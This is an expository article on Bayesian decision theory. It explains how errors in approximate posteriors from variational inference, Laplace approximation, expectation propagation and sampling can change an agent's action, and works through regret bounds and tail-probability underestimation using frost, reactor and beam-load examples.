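# How errors in an approximate posterior change an agent's decisions

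## From an approximate belief to an action

Bayesian decision theory describes how an agent, which may be a person, an organisation or a computer program, should choose when it does not know all the relevant facts. The agent expresses its uncertainty as a probability distribution, revises it into a posterior distribution when evidence arrives, and takes the action with the lowest expected loss under the posterior. For many models nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so agents use an approximate posterior, which is a simpler distribution or a set of samples. An approximate posterior can lead to a different action from the exact one even when the two are close, or to the same action even when the approximation is crude.

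### The steps from evidence to action

Write θ for the unknown quantity, such as the temperature inside a reactor, and D for the evidence. The agent's model has two parts. The prior p(θ) gives the probability of each value of θ before the evidence, and the likelihood p(D | θ) gives the probability of seeing D if θ were the true value. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

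The numerator is usually easy to evaluate for any single θ, but p(D) is hard to compute because it adds up the numerator over every possible θ. *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2018) gives the example of n observations that come from K clusters with unknown centres. Written out, the sum has Kⁿ terms, one for each way of assigning observations to clusters. With two clusters and 100 observations, there are about 10³⁰ terms.

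From here on, p stands for the exact posterior and q for the approximation that replaces it. To get from either of them to an action, the agent needs a loss L(θ, a), the cost of taking action a when the truth is θ. The expected loss of an action under p is

R_p(a) = ∫ L(θ, a) p(θ) dθ

and the Bayes action a_p is the action that makes this smallest. (Maximizing expected utility is the same thing with the sign reversed.) An agent that has only q computes R_q(a) and takes a_q. So the chain runs from model and evidence to the posterior p, then to the approximation q, then to expected losses under q, and finally to the action a_q.

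The loss determines which features of the distribution matter. *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* (Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami, 2019) lists the Bayes actions for several common losses. When the task is to estimate a number, the best estimate is the mean under squared error and the median under absolute error. If the loss per unit differs between overestimates and underestimates, the best estimate is some other quantile. If the loss grows exponentially with overestimation, the best estimate depends heavily on the low end of the distribution.

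### Why exact inference can leave the loss aside

Bayes' rule does not involve the loss L, so a statistician can compute the posterior p once and give it to ten users with different losses, and each can use it to find the right action. Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani (2011) explain in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian* that this independence is why people commonly do inference first and choose an action afterwards.

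The guarantee covers p only. Put q in its place and the expected loss of each action shifts by

R_q(a) − R_p(a) = ∫ L(θ, a) [q(θ) − p(θ)] dθ

An error in q at a given θ thus counts in proportion to the loss at that θ. Suppose q shifts a small amount of probability from one value of θ to another. If the available actions differ in loss by the same amount at both values, the shift does not affect the choice between them, but if one action is harmless at the first value and catastrophic at the second, the same shift can reverse the choice. The best approximation is therefore undefined without a specified loss. As Morais and Pillow (2022) note in *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making*, changing the utility function leaves the posterior unchanged but may change the best approximation to it.

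Practitioners have often acted as if the guarantee still held. Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami object in *Correcting Predictions for Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2019) that the separation "is constantly being misused", because people apply decision rules that are correct for the true posterior to approximations of it.

### How the approximations arise

Most methods choose q by some general measure of its closeness to p. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two directions:

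KL(q‖p) = ∫ q(θ) log [q(θ)/p(θ)] dθ

KL(p‖q) = ∫ p(θ) log [p(θ)/q(θ)] dθ

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. KL(q‖p) and KL(p‖q) are both zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise, but KL(q‖p) averages the log ratio mainly over values that are likely under q, and KL(p‖q) mainly over values that are likely under p. Total variation is a simpler measure. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to any one event, and it equals ½ ∫ |p(θ) − q(θ)| dθ.

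Measures of the difference between p and q can disagree widely. Suppose the only outcomes are an accident and no accident, and an accident has probability 0.1 under p and 0 under q. Then KL(q‖p) is −log 0.9, or about 0.105 nats, total variation is 0.1, and KL(p‖q) is infinite.

Variational inference takes a simple family of distributions, such as all Gaussians or all factorized distributions (those that treat the unknowns as independent), and searches for the member q with the lowest KL(q‖p). The search does not require p(D), because log p(D) adds the same constant to KL(q‖p) for every q. The result is a single formula for q. Blei and colleagues note that the method tends to be faster than sampling but generally underestimates the variance of the posterior.

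The Laplace approximation is a Gaussian centred on the highest peak of p the agent can find, with a covariance equal to the inverse of the curvature of −log p at that peak. In *Laplace Redux*, Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) recommend it for neural networks because ordinary training already finds a peak and the Gaussian can be fitted afterwards. However, q then depends only on the shape of p near that peak. Different parameterizations of the same model also give different covariances, as *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) points out.

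The posterior is often a product of factors, one for the prior and one for each observation. Expectation propagation replaces each factor with a simple approximation, then improves the approximations one at a time. Each step removes one approximation, puts the exact factor back, and fits a new q to this hybrid by minimizing KL(hybrid‖q). For a Gaussian q, this means matching the hybrid's mean and variance. The aim is a q near the minimum of KL(p‖q), but each step minimizes the divergence only for its own hybrid, and the procedure may fail to converge. In *Expectation Propagation for Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Minka (2013, first published in 2001) tried the method on a posterior with three peaks. The standard version did not converge, but a restricted version did and, like the Laplace approximation and variational inference, captured only one peak.

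Monte Carlo sampling produces a list of values of θ instead of a formula, and the agent estimates an expected loss by averaging the loss over the list. The most common kind, Markov chain Monte Carlo, runs a random walk that in the long run visits each region in proportion to its probability under p. It would be exact with infinitely many samples, but as Kuśmierczyk and colleagues stress, a finite set is still an approximation.

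### Regret

The cost of acting on q instead of p is the regret:

R_p(a_q) − R_p(a_p)

Both terms use p, so regret is the extra expected loss calculated under the exact posterior. It is never negative, and it is zero whenever a_q is as good as a_p, however badly q describes everything else. Under squared error, for example, regret is the squared difference between the means of q and p, so a q with the right mean has zero regret even if its spread is badly wrong. Plummer (2026), in *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation*, calls q ε-adequate if the action it leads to has regret of at most ε.

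Lacoste-Julien and colleagues judge approximations by regret, and they show that KL(p‖q) is a special case of it. Suppose the action is to announce a whole distribution h, with loss −log h(θ). The best announcement under q is q itself, and its regret is exactly KL(p‖q). Choosing q to minimize KL(p‖q) therefore fits it to the decision of reporting a density, which may not be the decision the agent faces.

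Regret does not measure whether the model is right. If the prior or the likelihood is wrong, p is wrong too, and an agent with zero regret can still do badly in the world.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

The simplest decision with real stakes has two actions. A precaution costs c and prevents a loss B that would otherwise follow from some event, with c smaller than B. Let π be the probability of the event. With the precaution the agent loses c for certain. Without it, the agent loses B with probability π, an expected loss of πB. The precaution is the better choice when πB > c, that is, when

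π > c/B

The decision threshold is the ratio of the cost of protection to the loss it prevents. If frost protection costs 5 and frost would destroy a crop worth 100, the grower should protect the crop whenever the probability of frost exceeds 5%. Suppose the exact posterior gives 10% and the approximation gives 2%. A grower who relies on the approximation leaves the crop uncovered and has an expected loss of 10. Protection would have cost 5, so the regret is 5.

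The same reasoning applies to precautions that are imperfect or have side effects. If a needless precaution is worse than doing nothing by x, and missing an event is worse than having taken the precaution by y, the threshold is x/(x + y). In the earlier case, x is c and y is B − c, so the threshold is again c/B. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half.

Meteorologists have used this cost-loss model for decades. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, takes a ratio of 1/10 as typical for users of weather warnings. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on machine-learned weather forecasts, notes that preparing for an extreme event is often worthwhile even when its probability is small. The paper reports the value of its forecasts over a range of cost-loss ratios because users differ so much.

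Whether the difference between two probability estimates changes an agent's action depends on the agent's threshold for acting. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) compares formulas for combining two reports about the same question. When the reports are 0.3 and 0.8, averaging them gives 0.55 and multiplying their odds gives 0.63. An agent with a threshold of 0.5 acts on either result, but an agent with a threshold of 0.6 acts only if the odds are multiplied.

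The rule c/B assumes that the agent cares only about expected loss. Stephenson considers a month of daily forecasts for a hazard that strikes on one day in 30, with a cost-loss ratio of 1/10. Expected loss is lowest when the forecaster warns on 8% of the harmless days. A user who mainly wants to avoid a very bad month does best with warnings on 23% of the harmless days, and so should act at lower probabilities than c/B.

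### The nuclear plant

Lacoste-Julien and colleagues illustrate the problem with an operator who does not know the temperature of a power plant. The operator can shut the plant down at a moderate cost or keep it running, which leads to a meltdown if the temperature is above a critical value. The posterior has two peaks, a large one at safe temperatures and a small one around the critical value. The paper compares three ways of choosing a single Gaussian to approximate this posterior.

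Suppose the posterior has 90% of its probability in a peak at 300 degrees with standard deviation 10, and 10% in a peak at 360 degrees with standard deviation 5. The critical temperature is 350 degrees. A shutdown has a loss of 5 and a meltdown has a loss of 100, so the threshold for shutting down is a 5% probability of meltdown.

| Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability above 350° | Action |
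|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior p | 306 | 20.4 | 9.8% | Shut down |
| q₁, lowest KL(q‖p) | 300 | 10 | below 0.0001% | Keep running |
| q₂, lowest KL(p‖q) | 306 | 20.4 | 1.6% | Keep running |
| q₃, lowest regret | 330 | 15 | 9.1% | Shut down |

The Gaussian q₁ covers the large peak and leaves out the small one. Its KL(q‖p) is about 0.105 nats, the same as in the two-valued example, because in both cases the approximation reduces a 10% probability to almost zero. The Laplace approximation would give nearly the same curve. The Gaussian q₂ has exactly the right mean and variance but puts far too little probability above 350 degrees. An operator who relies on either Gaussian keeps the plant running, with an expected loss of 9.8 instead of 5.

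Only q₃ leads to a shutdown, but it describes the temperature poorly. It puts 59% of its probability between 320 and 345 degrees, where the exact posterior puts 2%. With two actions, every Gaussian that gives more than 5% to temperatures above 350 degrees also has zero regret, so choosing a Gaussian by its decision alone does not guarantee a sensible one.

That becomes a problem when the operator has a second decision to make. Suppose an adjustment is worthwhile only if there is more than a 50% chance that the temperature exceeds 320 degrees. The exact probability is 12%, so the operator should make no adjustment. Both q₁ (2%) and q₂ (25%) lead to that choice, but q₃ (75%) leads the operator to make a needless adjustment.

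Morais and Pillow rebuilt the reactor problem with working inference algorithms and found the same pattern. An agent using the Gaussian from either variational inference or expectation propagation left the reactor on. An agent using a version of expectation propagation that takes the utility function into account shut it down, although Morais and Pillow call the fit "a poor visual approximation of the true posterior".

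Other decisions are less sensitive to the choice of method. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) reports 1,000 simulations of an artificial agent with three options, one of which was to defer. When the agent used a single best estimate with no uncertainty, deferring was never optimal. Its decisions differed relatively little between the Laplace approximation, expectation propagation and a more flexible non-Gaussian posterior.

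## When a small error changes the action, and what the change costs

When an error in q changes the action, the size of the change is a poor guide to the size of the loss. An agent close to the threshold may switch between two very different actions with almost no loss.

### The best expected loss is continuous, but the action can jump

The grower in the previous section pays 5 to protect a crop worth 100. If the probability of frost is π, the lowest expected loss the grower can achieve is

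V(π) = min(5, 100π)

V rises steadily from zero to 5 at the 5% threshold and stays there. Its slope changes abruptly at the threshold but its value doesn't jump, even though the grower switches from leaving the crop uncovered at 4.99% to covering it at 5.01%.

The same is true of decisions in general. If replacing p with q changes no action's expected loss by more than ε, then the lowest expected loss changes by at most ε, although a different action may now achieve it. By Claude Berge's maximum theorem of 1959, the lowest expected loss is continuous in the belief if expected loss is continuous in the belief and the action together and the set of actions is compact (for actions that are numbers, closed and bounded). The best actions satisfy a weaker condition: if a sequence of beliefs approaches a limit, and the best actions for those beliefs approach some action, then that action is one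 of the best at the limit. The best action can therefore jump at the threshold, where covering the crop and leaving it are equally good.

A small error can also change the action greatly when the actions form a continuous range. Suppose a rescue team can search around any one point on a 100-kilometre road. The exact posterior gives a 51% chance that a missing walker is near kilometre 10 and a 49% chance of near kilometre 90. If the approximation reverses the two figures, the search moves 80 kilometres, but the chance of success falls only from 51% to 49%.

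V describes an agent with exact beliefs, but an agent that acts on an approximation q has an expected loss of R_p(a_q), which can jump as q changes. If the exact probability of frost is 10%, the grower's regret is zero when the approximate probability is above 5%, and 5 when it is below. A shift in q from 5.1% to 4.9% therefore raises the expected loss by 5. If the exact probability is 5.1%, the same shift raises it by 0.1.

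### Stable and unstable decisions

Kadane and Chuang (1978), in *Stable Decision Problems*, ask when small errors are guaranteed to cause only small regret. They consider a sequence of exact distributions and a sequence of approximations that both converge to the same distribution. At each step, the agent takes an action that is optimal, or nearly optimal, under the approximation. The decision problem is strongly stable if regret always shrinks to zero as the distributions converge and the agent's tolerance for near-optimal actions shrinks. The definition also allows for small errors in the loss function.

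A two-action example in the technical-report version, Kadane and Chuang (1976), shows how stability can fail. The right action depends on whether θ is above a cutoff. The decision is strongly stable if H puts zero probability on the cutoff itself, and can be unstable otherwise. In the reactor problem, suppose the exact posterior puts 10% of its probability at 350.01 degrees, the approximation puts that 10% at 349.99, and both put the rest far below the critical 350. Relying on the approximation, the operator keeps the plant running and has a regret of 5, even if the gap shrinks to a millionth of a degree.

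Kadane and Chuang use convergence in distribution, which treats these two posteriors as nearly identical, whereas total variation stays at 0.1 however narrow the gap is. But even when total variation is small, regret can be large if the loss is unbounded. Their example is estimating an unbounded number under squared error. If the approximation leaves out a one-in-a-thousand chance that the number is 1,000, total variation is at most 0.001, but the mean is wrong by about 1, so regret is about 1. If the omitted value is a million, the mean is wrong by about 1,000 and regret is about a million. They conclude that squared error on the whole real line is unstable with any opinion of finite variance.

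They also prove that the decision is strongly stable, whatever the agent's opinion, if the loss is bounded and is continuous in θ uniformly across actions. Squared error meets these conditions when the unknown number has a bounded range. However, the theorem describes a limit and does not give the amount of loss a particular error could cause.

### An upper bound on regret

A short argument gives a figure. Let ε be the largest error that q makes in the expected loss of any action:

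ε = max over a of |R_q(a) − R_p(a)|

Three inequalities then connect the loss of the chosen action to the loss of the best one:

1. R_p(a_q) ≤ R_q(a_q) + ε, because q misjudges a_q by at most ε.
2. R_q(a_q) ≤ R_q(a_p), because a_q is the best action under q.
3. R_q(a_p) ≤ R_p(a_p) + ε, because q misjudges a_p by at most ε.

Putting them together gives

R_p(a_q) − R_p(a_p) ≤ 2ε

The factor of two is there because q can both understate the loss of the wrong action and overstate the loss of the right one. Kadane and Chuang use the same chain of inequalities to prove their stability theorem.

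Now suppose every loss lies between 0 and B. Going from p to q removes probability from some values of θ and adds the same amount to others, and that amount is the total variation. At worst, all of it moves between values with loss 0 and values with loss B. So ε is at most B times total variation, and

regret ≤ 2B × total variation

Some decisions reach this limit. If the right action has zero loss and the wrong one has loss B, the threshold is one half. When the exact probability is 60% and the approximate one is just under 50%, the total variation is about 0.1, and the agent chooses the other action. Its expected loss is then 0.6B instead of 0.4B, a regret of 0.2B.

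A tighter bound holds for a precaution that costs c and prevents a loss B. The expected losses of the two actions differ by |πB − c|, which is B times the distance between π and the threshold c/B. A wrong choice therefore costs B times the margin under p. The approximation can reverse the choice only if the threshold lies between the exact probability and the approximate one, so the error must be at least as large as that margin. Hence

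regret ≤ B × |error in the probability of the event|

More generally, if a needless precaution has a loss of x and a missed event has a loss of y, the regret of a wrong choice is (x + y) times the margin. For the precaution, x + y equals B. Plummer assigns a loss of 1 to either mistake in classification, so x + y is 2 and the regret of choosing the wrong class is twice the margin.

The three Gaussians from the reactor example show how much the two bounds can differ. B is 100 there and the threshold is 5%.

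| Gaussian | Total variation from p | 2B × total variation | Error in probability above 350° | B × that error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₁, lowest KL(q‖p) | 0.10 | 20 | 9.8 points | 9.8 | 4.8 |
| q₂, lowest KL(p‖q) | 0.36 | 71 | 8.2 points | 8.2 | 4.8 |
| q₃, lowest regret | 0.72 | 145 | 0.7 points | 0.7 | 0 |

The Gaussian farthest from p in total variation has no regret, and the general bound on its regret, 145, is useless because no loss exceeds 100. The bound based on the event is much closer to the actual regret for all three. Watson and Holmes (2015), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, give a similar but simpler case, in which a statistician fits a normal distribution to data from an exponential one. With plenty of data, the estimated mean may be barely affected, but the estimated probability that a value falls in a particular interval can be badly wrong.

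Morais and Pillow warn that an approximation chosen by KL divergence could still lead to arbitrarily poor decisions. That is true if losses are unbounded. If losses are at most B, regret is at most B√(2 KL), because Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by √(KL/2). But this bound on regret is loose. For q₁, which has a KL(q‖p) of 0.105 nats, it allows a regret of 46.

### How the stakes amplify an error

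B multiplies the error in both bounds. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the probability of an event can cause a loss of at most 0.1 if B is 100, and at most 1,000 if B is a million.

If the loss B grows while the cost c of the precaution stays fixed, the threshold c/B falls, and smaller probabilities begin to affect the choice. Suppose an event has an exact probability of 0.2% and an approximate probability of 0.02%, and the precaution costs 5. If the event would cause a loss of 100, the threshold is 5%, far above both probabilities, so the error has no effect. If the loss would be 10,000, the threshold is 0.05%, which lies between the two probabilities. The agent then skips the precaution and has an expected loss of 20 instead of 5. The regret is 15, three times the cost of the precaution, although the total variation is only 0.0018.

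The two kinds of mistake have very different limits. Write t for the threshold c/B. Wrongly skipping the precaution has a regret of

πB − c = c(π/t − 1)

so if the exact probability is ten times the threshold, the regret is nine times the cost of the precaution. Wrongly taking the precaution has a regret of c − πB, which is never more than c. An agent with a cheap precaution against a large loss therefore has much more to fear from an approximation that understates the probability than from one that overstates it.

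If every loss, including c, grows by the same factor, the threshold does not change. The same errors then reverse the same choices, but the extra loss from each reversal grows by that factor.

### The information distance to a reversal

Methods such as variational inference judge an approximation by its KL divergence, so it is useful to know how small a divergence can reverse a decision. Plummer defines the information cost of an action as the smallest KL divergence from the current approximation to any distribution under which that action would be optimal. For a yes-or-no event with equally costly mistakes, the cost of reaching the decision boundary from a belief π is kl(½‖π). Here kl is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions. For a general threshold t it is

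kl(t‖π) = t log(t/π) + (1 − t) log[(1 − t)/(1 − π)]

The formula depends on only two numbers, π and t, even when θ is complicated. The way to raise the event's probability from π to t with the least divergence is to multiply q by t/π wherever the event occurs and by (1 − t)/(1 − π) everywhere else. This keeps the shape of the distribution the same inside each region, so the total divergence is just the divergence between two yes-or-no distributions, one with probability π and the other with probability t.

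Take a belief of 0.25 and a threshold of 0.5:

kl(0.5‖0.25) = 0.5 log 2 + 0.5 log(0.5/0.75) = 0.3466 − 0.2027 = 0.144 nats

For a belief of 0.0005 and a threshold of 0.001, the calculation gives

kl(0.001‖0.0005) = 0.001 log 2 + 0.999 log(0.999/0.9995) = 0.000693 − 0.000500 = 0.00019 nats

Both changes double the probability, but doubling the smaller probability takes about 740 times less information. Doubling a rare event's probability π takes about 0.39π nats, so the information needed shrinks in proportion to π. Total variation shrinks similarly, from 0.25 for the larger change to 0.0005 for the smaller.

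Watson and Holmes consider every distribution within a chosen KL divergence of the agent's model and find the worst expected loss of each action among them. Approximate inference is part of their motivation, and they describe methods such as variational inference as "misspecified by design". When an agent is deciding whether to take a precaution against an event, the worst case for doing nothing is the distribution that gives the event its highest probability. Within 0.01 nats, a belief of 50% can rise only to 57%, but a belief of 1% can rise to 2.7%, and a belief of 0.1% can rise eightfold, to 0.8%.

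The approximation is guaranteed to lead to the right choice if KL(p‖q) is less than kl(t‖π), with π taken from q. Variational inference minimizes KL(q‖p) instead, and the right choice is guaranteed if that is less than kl(t‖π) with π taken from the exact posterior. In the reactor example, the exact probability of 9.8% is only 0.015 nats from the threshold of 5%. Any Gaussian with KL(q‖p) below 0.015 would have led to the right action, but the best available one, q₁, had 0.105.

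An operator who does not know p might calculate the distance from q alone, which can be badly misleading. The threshold is 0.55 nats from q₁ but 0.025 nats from q₂, so the choice to keep running looks about twenty times more secure under q₁. This happens because q₁ misses the second peak altogether. Plummer extends these distances to general decisions and to a tolerance for some regret.

### When the errors are random

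The bounds describe the worst that an error of a given size can do. Bontempi (2023), in *Between accurate prediction and poor decision making*, calculates the average cost when the estimates of the probability and of the losses are noisy. In the notation above, the two actions differ in expected loss by

δ = yπ − x(1 − π)

where y is the cost of missing the event and x the cost of a needless precaution. The agent estimates δ and acts on its sign. Bontempi assumes that the estimate is normally distributed around the true δ with standard deviation σ. The agent then chooses wrongly with probability Φ(−|δ|/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Each wrong choice costs |δ|, so the expected extra loss is

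Δ = |δ| Φ(−|δ|/σ)

Suppose x + y is 100 and the probability estimate has a standard error of two percentage points, so σ is 2. An agent exactly at the threshold loses nothing on average, because both actions are equally good. With a margin of one point, the agent chooses wrongly 31% of the time and loses 1 each time, for an average loss of 0.31. With a margin of six points, it loses 6 when it chooses wrongly, but this happens only about once in 740 decisions, so the average loss is 0.008. The expected extra loss peaks at 0.17σ, when |δ| is about three quarters of σ.

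Bontempi's main conclusion is that errors in the costs can do as much harm as errors in the probability, and sometimes more. With costs of 0.3 and 0.5, errors in the costs alone raised the expected loss to three times the optimum in some cases with a lopsided probability. Simulations that did not assume normal errors gave the same ranking.

Two problems weaken the comparison. It gives the costs and the probability the same standard errors, but an error of 0.1 is large for a cost of 0.3 and trivial for the same cost written as 300 in smaller units. The formula for σ also adds the variances of the two terms in δ as if they were independent, although both contain the same estimate of the probability. With costs of 0.3 and 0.5, this understates the effect of errors in the probability on σ by about 27%. Bontempi's general point still holds, because the threshold depends on the losses and an agent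 with the exact posterior can still use the wrong threshold.

The formula for Δ assumes that the estimate is right on average, so it is better suited to sampling noise than to systematic error. An approximation that consistently understates a probability can lead to the wrong choice every time.

### The flat-maximum objection

These reversals may not matter much if expected extra loss vanishes at the threshold. An agent near the threshold is almost indifferent, so the wrong action is almost as good as the right one. Decision theorists call this the flat maximum, meaning that expected utility changes little near its peak when the decision changes.

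In *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, the psychologists von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) found that experiments that pay people for correct answers barely penalize a poor decision rule. In one example, a subject earns a cent for saying correctly which of two objects is brighter and nothing for a wrong answer. The best rule is to choose an object when the probability that it is brighter exceeds one half. A subject who uses any cutoff between one quarter and three quarters loses at most about 8% of the best possible earnings, and one who picks a new cutoff at random on every trial loses less than 12%.

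The cost is low because the wrong cutoff affects only some trials, and those are the ones where the choice matters least. Suppose the cutoff is wrong by d and every probability from 0 to 1 is equally common. The subject then chooses wrongly only when the probability lies between the two cutoffs, which happens on a fraction d of trials. The average margin on those trials is d/2. The average regret per trial is therefore

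(x + y) d²/2

With x + y equal to 2 cents and d equal to one quarter, this is 0.0625 cents, compared with best possible earnings of 0.75 cents a trial. Because d is squared, halving the error cuts the cost to a quarter. Similarly, Plummer shows that when the action is a number and expected loss is a smooth function of it, regret near the best action grows with the square of the error in the action.

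Von Winterfeldt and Edwards conclude that getting probabilities and payoffs exactly right is unimportant, and suggest that this is partly why the world survives so many bad decisions. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) treats the flatness as an advantage because users can choose among competing models by cost and ease of use.

The 8% figure is less general than it looks, in part because it is a percentage of earnings. The best rule gives a wrong answer on 25% of trials and the cutoff at one quarter on 31%, so the subject makes about a quarter more mistakes. The 8% figure also depends on a threshold of one half. If the grower's cutoff is off by the same 25 percentage points, at 30% instead of 5%, and every probability of frost is equally common, the average loss rises from 4.9 to 8.0, or by 64%. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards say that their argument about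 single choices carries little weight when there are about as few actions as states, which is the case here. They also concede that a small percentage can be a large sum, since 1% of a billion-dollar decision is $10 million.

Decisions that usually tolerate errors can become sensitive to them when the choice is hard. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, points out that when options are scored on several attributes, equal weights can be a poor substitute for the correct ones if the attributes are strongly negatively correlated. Many researchers had argued that equal weights work almost as well. An admissions committee needs no weights to prefer an applicant with high grades and high test scores to one with neither. Once the committee discards applicants who are worse than another on both counts, those who remain tend to be strong on one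 and weak on the other. For a typical set of such options, with a correlation of −0.93 between the two attributes and true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, scores based on equal weights explain only about 12% of the variance in the correct scores.

One reply to the flat-maximum objection is that the error in q may be many times the margin. This reply works when the margin is measured under q but not under p. If the exact probability of frost is 5.1% and the approximate one is almost zero, the error is about 50 times the margin under p, but the regret is only 0.1. A grower whose approximation gives 4% is one point below the threshold and expects a mistake to cost about 1, but if the exact probability is 30%, leaving the crop uncovered costs 25 more in expectation than covering it. Near-indifference under q is therefore reassuring only if the agent has independent reason to think that q is close to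 p, and the agent usually cannot calculate p.

Another reply is that many decisions may share one error. Suppose 10,000 growers each face a 6% chance of frost, so that a wrong choice costs each of them 1. If each has a separate estimate with a standard error of two points, about 3,100 choose wrongly and their total regret is about 3,100. If they all use the same estimate, with the same standard error, the expected total is still 3,100, but there is a 31% chance that all 10,000 choose wrongly and a 69% chance that none does. Sharing an error therefore makes very large total losses more likely, which matters to anyone who has to cover them. If the shared estimate is always two points too low, all 10,000 growers choose wrongly every time.

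The people affected may also have different stakes from the agent. Suppose a meltdown would mean a loss of 100 for the plant's operator and 2,000 for the people living nearby, while a shutdown would mean a loss of 5 for the operator and none for the residents. If the exact probability of a meltdown is 5.1% but the approximation gives 4.9%, the operator keeps the plant running. This adds only 0.1 to the operator's expected loss, but it leaves the residents with an expected loss of 102 that a shutdown would have prevented. The choice is close only because the operator's loss function leaves the residents out. With their losses included, the threshold for a shutdown would fall from 5% to 0.24%, and shutting down would clearly be better at either 4.9% or 5.1%. If the exact probability is 4.9% and the approximation gives 5.1%, the error benefits the residents because the operator shuts the plant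 down. Random errors in both directions roughly cancel out for the residents, but an approximation that regularly understates the probability of a meltdown leaves them worse off every time it changes the operator's decision.

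## Why tail probabilities are the weak point of approximate posteriors

A small precaution against a very large loss has a low decision threshold c/B, so the choice depends on the probability of a rare event. Approximate posteriors are often least accurate for such events. Standard fitting methods give the tails of p very little weight and often produce distributions with tails that are too thin.

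### Why fitting neglects the tails

KL(q‖p) averages over q, so a region where q is close to zero adds almost nothing to it directly, however much probability the region has under p. Missing a region increases the divergence indirectly, because the missing probability has to go somewhere else, where q then exceeds p. If a region has probability η under p, and q leaves it out but matches the shape of p elsewhere, the divergence is −log(1 − η), or about η nats when η is small. Leaving out a one-in-a-million event therefore adds about a millionth of a nat, regardless of how large a loss the event would cause.

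The usual fitting procedure adds to the problem. Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2020) explain in *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* that KL(q‖p) is popular largely for convenience, since its gradients require only averages over q. Programs commonly estimate these averages using random draws from q. If q gives an event a probability of 0.00001, only about one draw in 100,000 falls in that event, so a fitting run may collect no information about p in that region.

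A factorized approximation also tends to be too narrow when the unknowns are correlated. If p is Gaussian, the factorized Gaussian with the lowest KL(q‖p) has the exact means, but each of its variances is the reciprocal of a diagonal entry of the inverse covariance matrix. That reciprocal is the variance an unknown would have if all the others were known, which is smaller than its actual variance if it is correlated with them. A wider q would put probability on combinations of values that are very unlikely under p, which KL(q‖p) penalizes heavily. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025), which compares methods for regression, notes that factorized fits leave part of the posterior's tails uncovered, and that the gap grows with the correlation.

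Gaussian tails can be too thin even when the variance is right. Suppose p is a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian, and q is the Gaussian with the same mean and variance. Under q, the probability of a value more than three standard deviations above the mean is too low by a factor of 4.3, and at six standard deviations it is too low by a factor of about 290,000. This q has the lowest KL(p‖q) of any Gaussian, so fitting q with a divergence that averages over p instead of q does not solve the problem.

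### Two loads on a beam

Suppose a beam carries two loads, each measured as a deviation from its expected value. Under the exact posterior, the deviations are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The beam fails if their sum exceeds 5.196.

1. The exact variance of the sum is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3, so its standard deviation is 1.732. The failure point is three standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of failure is 0.00135.
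2. The inverse of the covariance matrix has 4/3 in both diagonal positions. The best factorized fit therefore gives each load a variance of 3/4.
3. The covariance matrices of p and q have determinants 0.75 and 0.5625. For these two Gaussians, KL(q‖p) is ½ log(0.75/0.5625), or 0.144 nats.
4. Under q the variance of the sum is 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, and its standard deviation is 1.225. The failure point is now 4.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of failure is 0.000011, about 122 times too low.

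If a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 10,000, it is worth taking when the probability of that loss exceeds 0.0001. An agent that relies on the approximate posterior q expects to lose 0.11 without the precaution, so it doesn't take it. The expected loss under the exact posterior is 13.5, so the regret is about 12.5.

The same fit has zero regret for estimating the mean load under squared error, because symmetry makes its means exact. In *Symmetry Guarantees Statistic Recovery in Variational Inference*, Marks, Paccagnan and van der Wilk (2026) consider a posterior that is symmetric about a point and a family of approximations that contains the mirror image of each of its members. If there is a single best fit, it must be symmetric about the same point, so its mean is right even when its shape is wrong. Symmetry doesn't determine the probability of failure. It only implies that the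 sum is as likely to be below −5.196 as above 5.196, which is true under both p and q.

The error grows quickly further out in the tail. The next table varies the failure point with p and q fixed, so KL(q‖p) is 0.144 nats in every row.

| Failure point, in exact standard deviations of the sum | Exact probability | Probability under q | Times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.079 | 2.0 |
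| 2 | 0.023 | 0.0023 | 9.7 |
| 3 | 0.00135 | 0.000011 | 122 |
| 4 | 0.000032 | 0.0000000077 | 4,100 |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 370,000 |

Very little of the divergence comes from the error in the failure probability. KL divergence is the sum of two terms, one for the difference in an event's probability and one for the differences in the distributions' shapes inside and outside that event. With the failure point at three standard deviations, the first term is 0.0013 nats, less than 1% of the total.

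A stronger correlation makes the underestimate much worse. If the correlation is ρ, the variance of the sum under q is 1 − ρ times the exact variance. At a correlation of 0.9, a three-standard-deviation event has a probability of about 10⁻²¹ under q, and the divergence is 0.83 nats.

Errors in tail probabilities also worsen decisions about how much to build. Suppose an engineer chooses a beam's capacity, and each unit of unused capacity adds a loss of 1 while each unit of overload adds a loss of 740. The best capacity is the one that the loads exceed with probability 1/741. That capacity is 5.196 under p and 3.674 under q. Under p, a beam with a capacity of 3.674 has a 1.7% chance of overload instead of 0.135%. A formula in Plummer for losses of this kind gives a regret of 5.8, which raises the expected loss from 5.7 to 11.5.

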